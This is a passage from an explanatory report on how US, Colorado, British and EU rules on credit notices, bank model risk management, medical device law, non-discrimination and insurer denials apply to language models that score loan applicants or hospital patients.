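The success with supplied rankings is also limited. The models returned only lists of feature names, so the test couldn't detect a false statement about why a feature mattered. In a letter to the applicant in our example, a language model might add that income was too low, although income had gained 5 points relative to the applicants who narrowly passed. It might also wrongly suggest that paying down the cards would be enough. Recovering all 35 lost points would bring the total only to 160, and the applicants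 who narrowly passed averaged 200.

The lender may not need a language model here. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted, so a table of 24 approved phrases would produce a lawful notice for any of these loans, at no cost and with no risk of inventing a reason. A language model could make the letter friendlier, explain what card utilisation means or translate the notice into Spanish, but each sentence it adds could be false. A cautious lender would keep the approved phrases fixed, let the language model write only the text around them, and have a program reject any letter that drops a phrase or mentions another factor. The lender would still have to validate the method that picks the reasons because, as Geng and colleagues note, SHAP values don't establish that a notice is legally sufficient.

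### New duties in Colorado

Colorado will add its own duties on January 1, 2027, under Senate Bill 26-189. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect. The new act drops the old law's broad governance duties and impact assessments in favour of individual rights (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026)).

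The act covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, and financial and lending services are on its list (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* (2026)). A scorecard probably falls under it as well as a language model, so a lender can't avoid the law by choosing the simpler method. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists the main duties:

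- tell people before using the technology for such a decision
- give them information within 30 days of an adverse outcome
- let them correct their data and obtain meaningful human review, in certain circumstances
- keep compliance records for at least three years

The 30-day period resembles the one in Regulation B, so lenders may be able to meet both requirements with one letter. The choice of model matters more for correction and review. Suppose our applicant proves that the late payment was a bank error. With a scorecard, the lender replaces the 20 points with the correct figure and recalculates the total. With a prompted model, chance or a change of version could also move the score, so the lender would have to score both the original and the corrected file several times on the same version to isolate the effect of the correction.

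A person reviewing a refusal faces a similar difficulty. With a scorecard, the reviewer can see which points led to the refusal and ask whether they make sense for this applicant. With a language model, the reviewer can read the applicant's file and form a separate opinion, but can't easily find any mistake in the first decision.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights much more important for credit.

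The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sold lenders a score from a language model would be in much the same position, and adding a bank employee who nearly always follows the score would not change that.

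In the second case, decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

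The Court also suggested that a company might explain a score by telling people how much the result would have changed with different data. A lender using a prompted model can produce this kind of explanation more easily than a US list of principal reasons, because it only has to change the file and score it again. In the invented example above, the lender could tell the applicant that typical card use would have lowered the score from about 0.20 to 0.13, below the refusal threshold of 0.15. The lender should get this figure by rescoring the file, not by asking the model to predict it, since language models are poor at predicting which changes would reverse their own decisions.

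Explaining the procedure "actually applied" is harder. The lender can disclose the prompt, the data in it and the threshold, but it can't describe how the model got from the words in the file to 0.20, and the vendor probably can't either. A court can order a company to hand over a trade secret, but that wouldn't help if nobody has the explanation. The judgment doesn't settle whether an account of the inputs, the threshold and the effect of changing each input would be enough.

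## Can such a system pass a bank's model risk management?

A prompted language model rented from a vendor would probably fail if a bank held it to the standards for a scorecard. A fine-tuned open model could pass with a lot of extra work, and boosted trees would pass most easily. However, the main US guidance on model risk has not covered generative AI since April 17, 2026, so American banks largely decide for themselves whether to apply those standards.

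### The change of rules in April 2026

Model risk management is how a bank develops, validates, documents and monitors its models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the guidance US banks followed for 15 years. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the agencies wrote it after a financial crisis in which banks had trusted complex risk models without enough independent challenge.

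The two agencies and the FDIC have now replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A law firm's comparison, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), brings out how much looser the new guidance is:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method based on theory or assumptions | Only "complex" methods, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
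| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Size of bank | No general threshold | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Vendor models | Obtain evidence of how the vendor developed the model; plan for disruption | Understand and monitor the model; no explicit contingency plan |
| Effect of not complying | Unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

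In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". They said a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. In another footnote, they kept the power to act against breaches of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. If a bank's language model refuses applicants for reasons the bank can't identify, the bank could therefore still face action under credit law or the general duty to operate safely, rather than the guidance.

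The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). People had relied on that guidance in arguments about refusal notices and fair lending, according to *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a FINOS blog post by a software vendor's employee.

In the same bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The request was still only planned in June, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

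According to Reuters' sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and to say whether they have "kill switches" and plans for a vendor's failure. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a new list of questions and risk tiers for their examiners.

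### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework covers their use in ordinary banking, including credit decisions, and the OCC considers it most relevant to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

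The framework has 16 components, from data governance to internal audit. Its main idea is that controls should depend on the harm a failure could cause, the system's authority and how closely people supervise it, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same logic, a language model that refuses card applications needs tighter controls than a much stronger one that summarises files for loan officers.

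According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework creates no expectations for banks, though it does show what examiners may look at. In the law firm's summary, model risk principles "may be instructive", but a bank may adapt them to a system that gives varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the OCC's framework leaves borrowers unprotected, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It says the framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

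The first complaint is mostly fair. Morrison Foerster's summary mentions that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but the OCC only suggests that banks consider the problem. The second is overstated because the framework discusses boards and senior managers, though it only suggests what they may do. The third has some basis. The OCC doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk, but it suggests that a board may establish one.

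Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every credit refusal made by AI and independent audits of lending models. US applicants already have a right to the principal reasons for a refusal, so the audits would be the bigger change.

The case for flexibility is that rules written for statistical models fit language models badly. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, thinks AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide what to use it for. Even the critical article in American Banker accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it.

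Flexibility makes more sense for a writing assistant than for a credit model, because a correct answer is hard to define for a tool that drafts emails, and back-testing the tool is harder still. When a language model scores applicants, the bank can compare each score with whether the borrower later repays or defaults. The old tests therefore work well on it, and the exclusion is hard to justify for this use.

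### Which systems are "generative"?

SR 26-2 doesn't define generative AI, so several designs in the credit and clinical tests are hard to classify. FINOS reads the exclusion as covering language-model classifiers and loan-underwriting systems that retrieve documents for a language model. That seems right for a prompted model that writes a score and an explanation, but less clearly right for a frozen language model that only turns each file into an embedding, which a logistic regression converts into a probability.

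No regulator has settled whether that system counts as generative, but the argument that it doesn't seems stronger. The system never generates text. It turns input data into a quantitative estimate, much as SR 26-2 defines a model, and the bank fits the final step to its own borrowers. The agencies gave rapid change as their reason for excluding generative AI, and that reason doesn't apply to a frozen file. On the other side, the system's largest part was trained to generate text and remains as opaque as before.

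| Design | Writes text to produce the score? | Learns from the bank's outcomes? | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard or boosted trees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Embeddings from FinBERT, which isn't built to generate text | No | Yes | Probably |
| Embeddings from a frozen generative model | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Fine-tuned language model, answer-token probabilities | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Prompted language model, answer-token probabilities | No | No | Probably not |
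| Prompted language model that writes a score | Yes | No | No |

It is also unclear whether the definition covers some older techniques. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, thinks it may exclude k-means clustering, a common way of sorting customers into groups.

This boundary creates an odd incentive, because a bank can leave the guidance's scope by replacing its logistic regression with a prompted language model, which is harder to understand. But the bank gains little by arguing that a borderline system is generative. It won't be criticized merely for departing from SR 26-2, and it must control the risk either way, so it is sensible to validate any system that produces a credit score.

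### What a validator would ask for

Federal Reserve Governor Barr, in *AI, fintechs, and banks*, said that banking decisions must be "well-controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and that generative AI's varying answers are hard to reconcile with these requirements. The principles in SR 26-2 turn the requirements into specific checks. Banks rarely publish validation reports, so the ratings below are estimates based on the published experiments.

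| Check | Prompted vendor model | Fine-tuned open model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Weak | Partial | Good |
| Outcomes analysis | Slow | Slow | Good |
| Monitoring | Difficult | Good | Good |
| Documentation | Partial | Good | Good |
| Vendor validation | Weak | Partial | Unnecessary if the bank built the model |
| Effective challenge | Limited | Good, with specialist staff | Good |

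**Conceptual soundness.** To understand why the design should work, the validator asks which data the model was trained on, why the developers chose these inputs and what they assumed. For boosted trees, the bank can provide the training loans, the code and the SHAP values. The validator might notice that a higher interest rate raises the predicted chance of repayment, as in the LendingClub model, and ask for an explanation.

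If a bank fine-tunes an open model, it can supply the labelled loans but usually not the original training text, and associations learned from that text can survive fine-tuning. If it prompts a vendor's model, it can supply only the prompt, the code that turns each row into text, and its reasons for choosing them.

Where a theoretical review isn't practical, SR 26-2 lets a validator rely on measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. A prompted model is likely to fail that comparison. In the Taiwanese card data, for example, Claude was clearly worse than a random forest at ranking clients. The validator would ask why the bank didn't use the forest. A new lender could reasonably answer that it has almost no labelled loans to train one on, but a bank with 24,000 past borrowers couldn't.

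**Outcomes analysis.** Here the validator compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank approves 2,000 people with an average predicted risk of 5%. It should expect about 100 defaults. If everyone has the same risk and the defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7

so the count should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of such groups. A count of 140 would suggest that the scores are too low. (In a recession, many borrowers default together, so the real range is wider.)

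This calculation works for any model, but the validator also wants evidence before the bank starts using the scores. The bank can fit boosted trees to loans from 2022 and test them on loans from 2024. Old loans are a less convincing test of a language model, because its training text may cover the same period.

The bank can instead score new applicants without using the scores in its decisions, then wait for the loans to mature. By then the vendor may have retired a hosted model, but an open model will still be available, which is a strong practical reason to choose one.

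SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A new lender could use this exception and cap the size of its first loans.

**Monitoring.** The agencies ask banks to check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. They don't list changes to the model itself, presumably because a saved scorecard doesn't change on its own. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) contrasts a credit model, which a bank validates before use, with a leading language model, which its vendor updates continuously.

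Many lenders track the population stability index, which measures how far the mix of scores has moved:

PSI = Σ over score bands (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is the share of applicants in a band when the bank developed the model, and a is the share now. If the low-, medium- and high-risk bands held 60%, 30% and 10% of applicants at first and hold 45%, 33% and 22% now, the index is 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, an index above 0.10 deserves investigation and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift.

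With a rented language model, a value of 0.14 could reflect a change by the vendor instead of a change in the applicants. To check, the bank can rescore the same 500 old files every week. If their scores have moved too, the applicants aren't the whole explanation. This costs about five cents a week at the price of OpenAI's decision service. Responding to a vendor's change is harder, because the bank can't restore the old version.

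**Documentation.** For boosted trees, the bank keeps the fitted model, the training data and the code, and can reproduce any past score. For a fine-tuned open model, the bank must also record the serving software and hardware.

For a prompted model, the bank first has to define what counts as "the model". FINOS argues that banks must now do this themselves in contracts, board reports and validation documents. The definition should include the prompt, the format of the row, the examples, the version name, the settings and the rule that turns the output into a score, since changing any of them can change who gets credit. Rewording the prompt then counts as a model change and needs approval. The bank can record all this and save every answer, but it may not be able to reproduce those answers.

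**Vendor validation.** The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, but they consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. Lenders already buy credit scores from companies that keep their models secret, but those companies build the scores from credit records and can name the key factors that lowered a particular person's score. The vendor of a general language model developed it for other purposes and can't supply those factors.

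A bank can ask the vendor for notice of changes, a fixed version and compensation for failures. But the American Banker article warns that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A bank that scored a million applicants in a year with OpenAI's decision service would pay about $100, so such a cap would limit the vendor's liability to about $100.

Four federal regulators have also proposed replacing the existing guidance documents on outside suppliers and are accepting comments until December 16, 2026. The new guidance too would be non-binding, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

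Although SR 26-2 no longer explicitly calls for a contingency plan, a bank that rents its scoring model still needs one. The obvious fallback is a scorecard, but a bank that must keep a validated scorecard ready has less reason to rent a language model.

**Effective challenge** is the agencies' term for criticism by people who have the expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. With boosted trees, a validator can fit a rival model in an afternoon and demand that the original be retrained without a suspicious column. With a fine-tuned open model, the validator can demand the same but needs more computing power and rarer skills.

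When a bank rents the model from a vendor, the validator can reject the system or ask for a different prompt or cut-off, but can't make the vendor remove an association between a postcode and default. The mortgage audits found that instructions in the prompt are an unreliable substitute.

### What banks are known to do

No named bank appears to have said publicly that it scores consumer applicants with a language model. Reuters reports that banks' use of AI has spread from virtual assistants to credit underwriting. According to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Neither report establishes that a language model produces the scores, since "AI" can also refer to boosted trees.

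The documented cases use AI for work surrounding the lending decision rather than the decision itself. First Internet Bank of Indiana used AI agents to cut compliance reviews of government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to less than one (PYMNTS, *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People*, 2026). Customers Bank in Pennsylvania ran a pilot that aimed to close commercial loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60 (PYMNTS, *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days*, 2026).

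Banks disagree about whether to validate generative AI. A Risk.net commentary, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, reports that most banks classified Microsoft's Copilot assistant and similar applications as productivity tools, which let them skip validation even under SR 11-7. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, however, validated such systems by default. The head of AI at another large bank said, "You cannot validate a foundation model."

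That may be true of a general model and all its possible uses, but a lender needs to validate only one use. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, takes roughly this view, and proposes that banks formally classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, validate them before use and allow only approved prompts. Sharma considers human review the most important control. Human review suits loan memos better than card applications, because a lender may handle thousands of card applications a day and a reviewer can't see what drove each score.

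The Risk.net commentary predicts that regulators will eventually write separate guidance for generative AI, based on what the more careful banks are doing by then. If so, a bank that skips validation now may have to do it later for a system it already depends on.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs and does not exclude generative AI. A prompted credit classifier at a large British bank would therefore almost certainly count as a model, and the bank would have to rate the classifier's risk and have it independently validated. FINOS confirmed in May 2026 that SS1/23 still applied and considered it stronger than the new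 US approach. A bank that lends in both countries may find it simplest to validate the system once, to the British standard.

The EU's AI Act is binding law and classifies systems by what they do. An AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, whether it uses boosted trees or a language model. It is less settled whether a plain logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. The duties for credit scoring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

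The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and test for accuracy and robustness. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. A lender must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

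A bank that writes a prompt to turn a general-purpose language model into a credit scorer would probably be the provider as well as the deployer, because it gave the system its high-risk purpose. It would then have to document a system whose main component it didn't build. But the Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the model's capabilities and limitations, and to publish a summary of the training content. A validator couldn't use either to explain why one applicant scored 0.20, but both are more than SR 26-2 requires a vendor to provide.

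Systems already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could keep using the same boosted trees for years under that exemption. But a bank that rents a language model might lose the exemption when the vendor retires that version, if regulators treat the replacement as a significant change.

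## What do health regulators require of a language model that scores patients?

In the United States, a readmission score from a logistic regression can usually avoid medical device regulation if the hospital shows clinicians the calculation. A score from a prompted language model probably can't, because nobody can show clinicians what produced it. Other federal duties are light, and the duty to document predictive tools in hospital record systems ends on December 28, 2026.

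### When a risk score is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted several kinds of software, including software for administrative support, such as population health management. A hospital that uses readmission scores only to decide how many nurses to hire can probably rely on the administrative exemption. If the hospital uses the scores to choose which patients get a nurse, it is influencing care and needs the exemption for clinical decision support instead.

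That exemption has four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
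4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated January 29. It replaced a January 6 version, which had replaced guidance from 2022. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance thought the FDA had added conditions that aren't in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner presented the January 6 version as a way to promote innovation in AI, but that its text never specifically mentions AI.

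### A readmission score under the first three conditions

The first condition depends on the data, not the model. In the clinical tests, the creatinine of the patient with heart failure rose from 1.1 to 1.9 to 2.8 over the year. The FDA generally doesn't count measurements from separate visits as a pattern, so these three results are ordinary medical information. Readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them remains a device whether it uses a logistic regression or a language model.

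The second condition allows a language model to read discharge summaries, which count as medical information. Information the model adds from its training may not qualify. The FDA expects outside medical information to be independently validated, as clinical guidelines are. It would continue to regulate a tool that made a specific diagnostic recommendation using information that nobody can trace to accepted sources. A general model's training text includes both textbooks and web forums, and it is unclear whether the FDA would count that text as information the tool uses.

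Software that gives one specific output, as a risk score does, fails the third condition. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A 30-day readmission score is fairly similar. The cardiovascular tool would still be a regulated device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, so an alert that a patient will need intensive care tonight probably would be too.

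### Can a clinician review the basis?

The fourth condition separates the two kinds of model. Suppose that our patient came in as an emergency, stayed five days and had visited the emergency department once in the past six months. The LACE index, whose points come from a logistic regression, gives this result:

| Component | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 5 days | 4 |
| Acuity | Emergency admission | 3 |
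| Comorbidities | Heart failure | 2 |
| Emergency department visits | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

The patient just reaches the usual threshold for high risk. A nurse who has seen the creatinine results can also tell that the score leaves out the patient's kidney disease. Including it raises the comorbidity points from 2 to 5 and the total to 13.

A prompted model might instead return a probability of 0.31 and a sentence about heart failure and worsening kidney function. The nurse can check whether both facts are in the record, but not whether they produced the 0.31. In the kidney injury test, Qwen's explanations repeated XGBoost's reasons while its own predictions stayed close to chance.

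The hospital could argue that the "basis" is the patient's record, which the nurse can read. That argument works better for a recommendation such as "check potassium, because the patient takes furosemide", which the nurse can compare with a guideline. The nurse has no guideline for checking why a patient's risk is 0.31 rather than 0.15. A nurse who reads the whole record forms a separate opinion rather than reviewing the score.

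The 2022 guidance recommended giving users a plain-language summary of the algorithm's logic, the data used to develop it and its validation results. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the latest changes as incremental, so a similar summary is still a sensible target. A hospital can write this summary for a logistic regression and a reasonable version for boosted trees. For a rented language model, the hospital can describe the prompt and its own validation, but not the model's training data or logic.

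The FDA's leniency on single outputs applies only to software that meets the other conditions, so a prompted score that fails the fourth condition would not qualify. It would then need FDA authorisation, unless another exemption or enforcement policy covered it. After authorisation, the manufacturer would have to control changes to the device, which is hard when a vendor can update or retire the underlying model.

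A hospital can avoid much of this by using the language model to extract facts from the notes and a logistic regression to calculate the score. The nurse would see both the facts and the points. Someone would still have to check the facts, because about a quarter of Gemini's patient summaries in the emergency department study contained an unsupported claim.

### Has any such device been authorised?

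No authorised device in the United States or Europe appears to use a language model to score structured patient data. The FDA has authorised conventional machine learning for that purpose, including Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024, which estimates the risk of sepsis from up to 22 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. In Europe, the German language model assistant Prof. Valmed received device certification in 2025, but it answers doctors' questions from medical sources rather than scoring patients.

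Hospitals may be using language models this way even though no such device has been authorised. The FDA's list of AI devices omits exempt software and any tool whose maker wrongly assumes that it is exempt.

### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of its regulation deals specifically with "patient care decision support tools". The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The definition therefore covers a paper LACE form as well as a language model. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, notes that tools for scheduling, staffing and medical coding fall outside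 it.

Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had two continuing duties. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six traits, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in a letter that it doesn't prescribe the steps.

The duty covers most readmission models because they use age or sex. LACE uses neither, although some of the illnesses it counts are also disabilities. A discharge summary almost always states the patient's age and sex, often in the first sentence, and sometimes race. A language model that reads the summary therefore receives this information even if those columns are deleted from the table.

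A postcode doesn't measure race, so it may not trigger the duty to identify the tool, but the general ban on discrimination still applies. A careful hospital would compare the share of returning patients that the tool flags in each group. If the tool is a language model, the hospital would also change the stated race or sex in a sample of notes and score them again.

Two developments have narrowed the surrounding law without repealing section 92.210. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the regulation concerning gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. On July 23, 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids race discrimination in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, stresses that the change applies only to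 Title VI.

However, Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS may now be reluctant to act against a tool that unintentionally disadvantages one racial group. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk have not changed, and a hospital that ignored a known disparity would struggle to defend its efforts as reasonable.

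### The label that record systems are about to lose

Hospitals often get predictive tools from the company that supplies their electronic records. Since January 2025, a company with federally certified software has had to manage the risks of each predictive tool it supplies and give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises these facts, which include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

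Both requirements end on December 28, 2026, under a rule known as HTI-5. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed to cut 34 of its 60 criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule was much more modest. It cut 14 criteria but still removed the documentation duty for AI.

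According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. That objection is convincing, because a purchasing committee needs to know how a vendor validated a readmission score even if no nurse looks it up.

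ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap. A decision-support tool that meets the four conditions isn't a device, so after December 28 the nondiscrimination rule will be the main federal check on it. The hospital can still use its contract to demand the 31 facts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

The repeal makes less difference to a hospital that sends its own table rows to an outside language model. Covington describes the duty as covering tools that companies supplied as part of certified software, so it probably never applied to this arrangement. The vendor of a general model also couldn't have said much about how well the model predicts readmission, because the vendor didn't build it for that.

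### When an insurer refuses to pay

A patient who goes home without a nurse because of a low score generally receives no notice of the decision and no reasons for it. Patients have a right to both when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, which is the closest clinical counterpart to a credit refusal.

Federal benefits law (ERISA) requires most private employers' health plans to send a patient whose claim they refuse a notice with the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them. If the plan considers the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain how it applied that clinical judgement to the patient, or offer to explain free of charge. The patient can appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Since January 2026, a 2024 rule from the Medicare agency, CMS, has also required many government-funded and subsidised plans to give a specific reason when they refuse prior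 authorisation (approval before treatment).

An insurer that denies coverage must say which requirement the patient didn't meet, whereas a lender must name the factors that lowered an applicant's score. For example, the insurer might say that the plan covers inpatient rehabilitation only for people who can manage three hours of therapy a day, and that the patient can't. A reviewer can check that statement against the policy and the patient's record, even if a language model drafted it. A risk score alone isn't a reason for denial, because no plan excludes patients based on their score.

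Some rules also limit automated refusals of coverage. CMS told private Medicare plans in 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or another suitable professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. A California law that took effect in January 2025 goes further by forbidding AI tools to make such refusals and leaving them to licensed professionals.

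Human review can make a large difference. In WISeR, a CMS pilot, six companies use AI to process prior authorisation requests in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to records that Nonalgorithmic cites. So the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The system may be designed to approve only easy cases and pass on the others, so this isn't necessarily an error rate. But the companies earn part of their pay from savings on refusals, which gives them a reason to be strict. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six, partly over refusals that appeared inaccurate.

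The FDA will rarely be involved, because the administrative exemption in device law covers decisions about eligibility for health benefits. But Section 1557 applies to insurers that receive federal money, and forbids them to refuse a claim because of race, sex, age or disability. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* lists health insurers among the organisations that must examine their decision-support tools.

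### Device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Its definition of a device expressly includes the prediction and prognosis of disease. The regulation normally doesn't cover software for planning beds or staff, but it could well cover a readmission score that determines an individual patient's care, whether the score comes from a logistic regression or a language model.

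The regulation's Rule 11 then sets the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before the manufacturer can sell it. An AI device that needs this assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act's duties for such products have been postponed to August 2028.

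A European hospital can build a device for its own patients without a notified body if it meets certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. It must document the device's design and performance. A hospital could do this for a logistic regression it fitted itself, but this would be much harder for a prompt sent to a vendor's model. It also isn't obvious that such a system counts as made within the hospital.

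### What a study should report

Regulators and hospitals depend on published studies to judge these tools, and two reporting guidelines list what a study should contain. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for any clinical prediction model, from logistic regression to neural networks. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts it to language models, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Neither is legally binding, and following them makes a study easier to judge but doesn't make it more accurate.

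TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to state when the model is meant to make its prediction, justify the sample size, explain how they handled missing data and fairness, and report calibration as well as ranking. They should also report whether performance differs between groups of patients. TRIPOD+AI also asks them to describe the model fully enough for others to use it. A list of weights is enough for a logistic regression, but the nearest equivalent for a prompted model is the exact prompt and model version, which become useless when the vendor retires that version.

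Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers should report the model's version, prompts and settings, and the dates of the text used in training and testing. Readers can use those dates to judge whether the training text might have included the test data. Researchers using a commercial model often can't supply all of these dates.

Comparisons of language models seem to fall short most often on calibration, repeated runs and results by patient group. Many report only AUC or accuracy from a single run, so a hospital can't tell whether a score of 0.31 means a 31% risk or whether the same patient would get 0.31 tomorrow. Sample size and timing are also common weaknesses, and ClinicRealm's mortality prediction test had both weaknesses.
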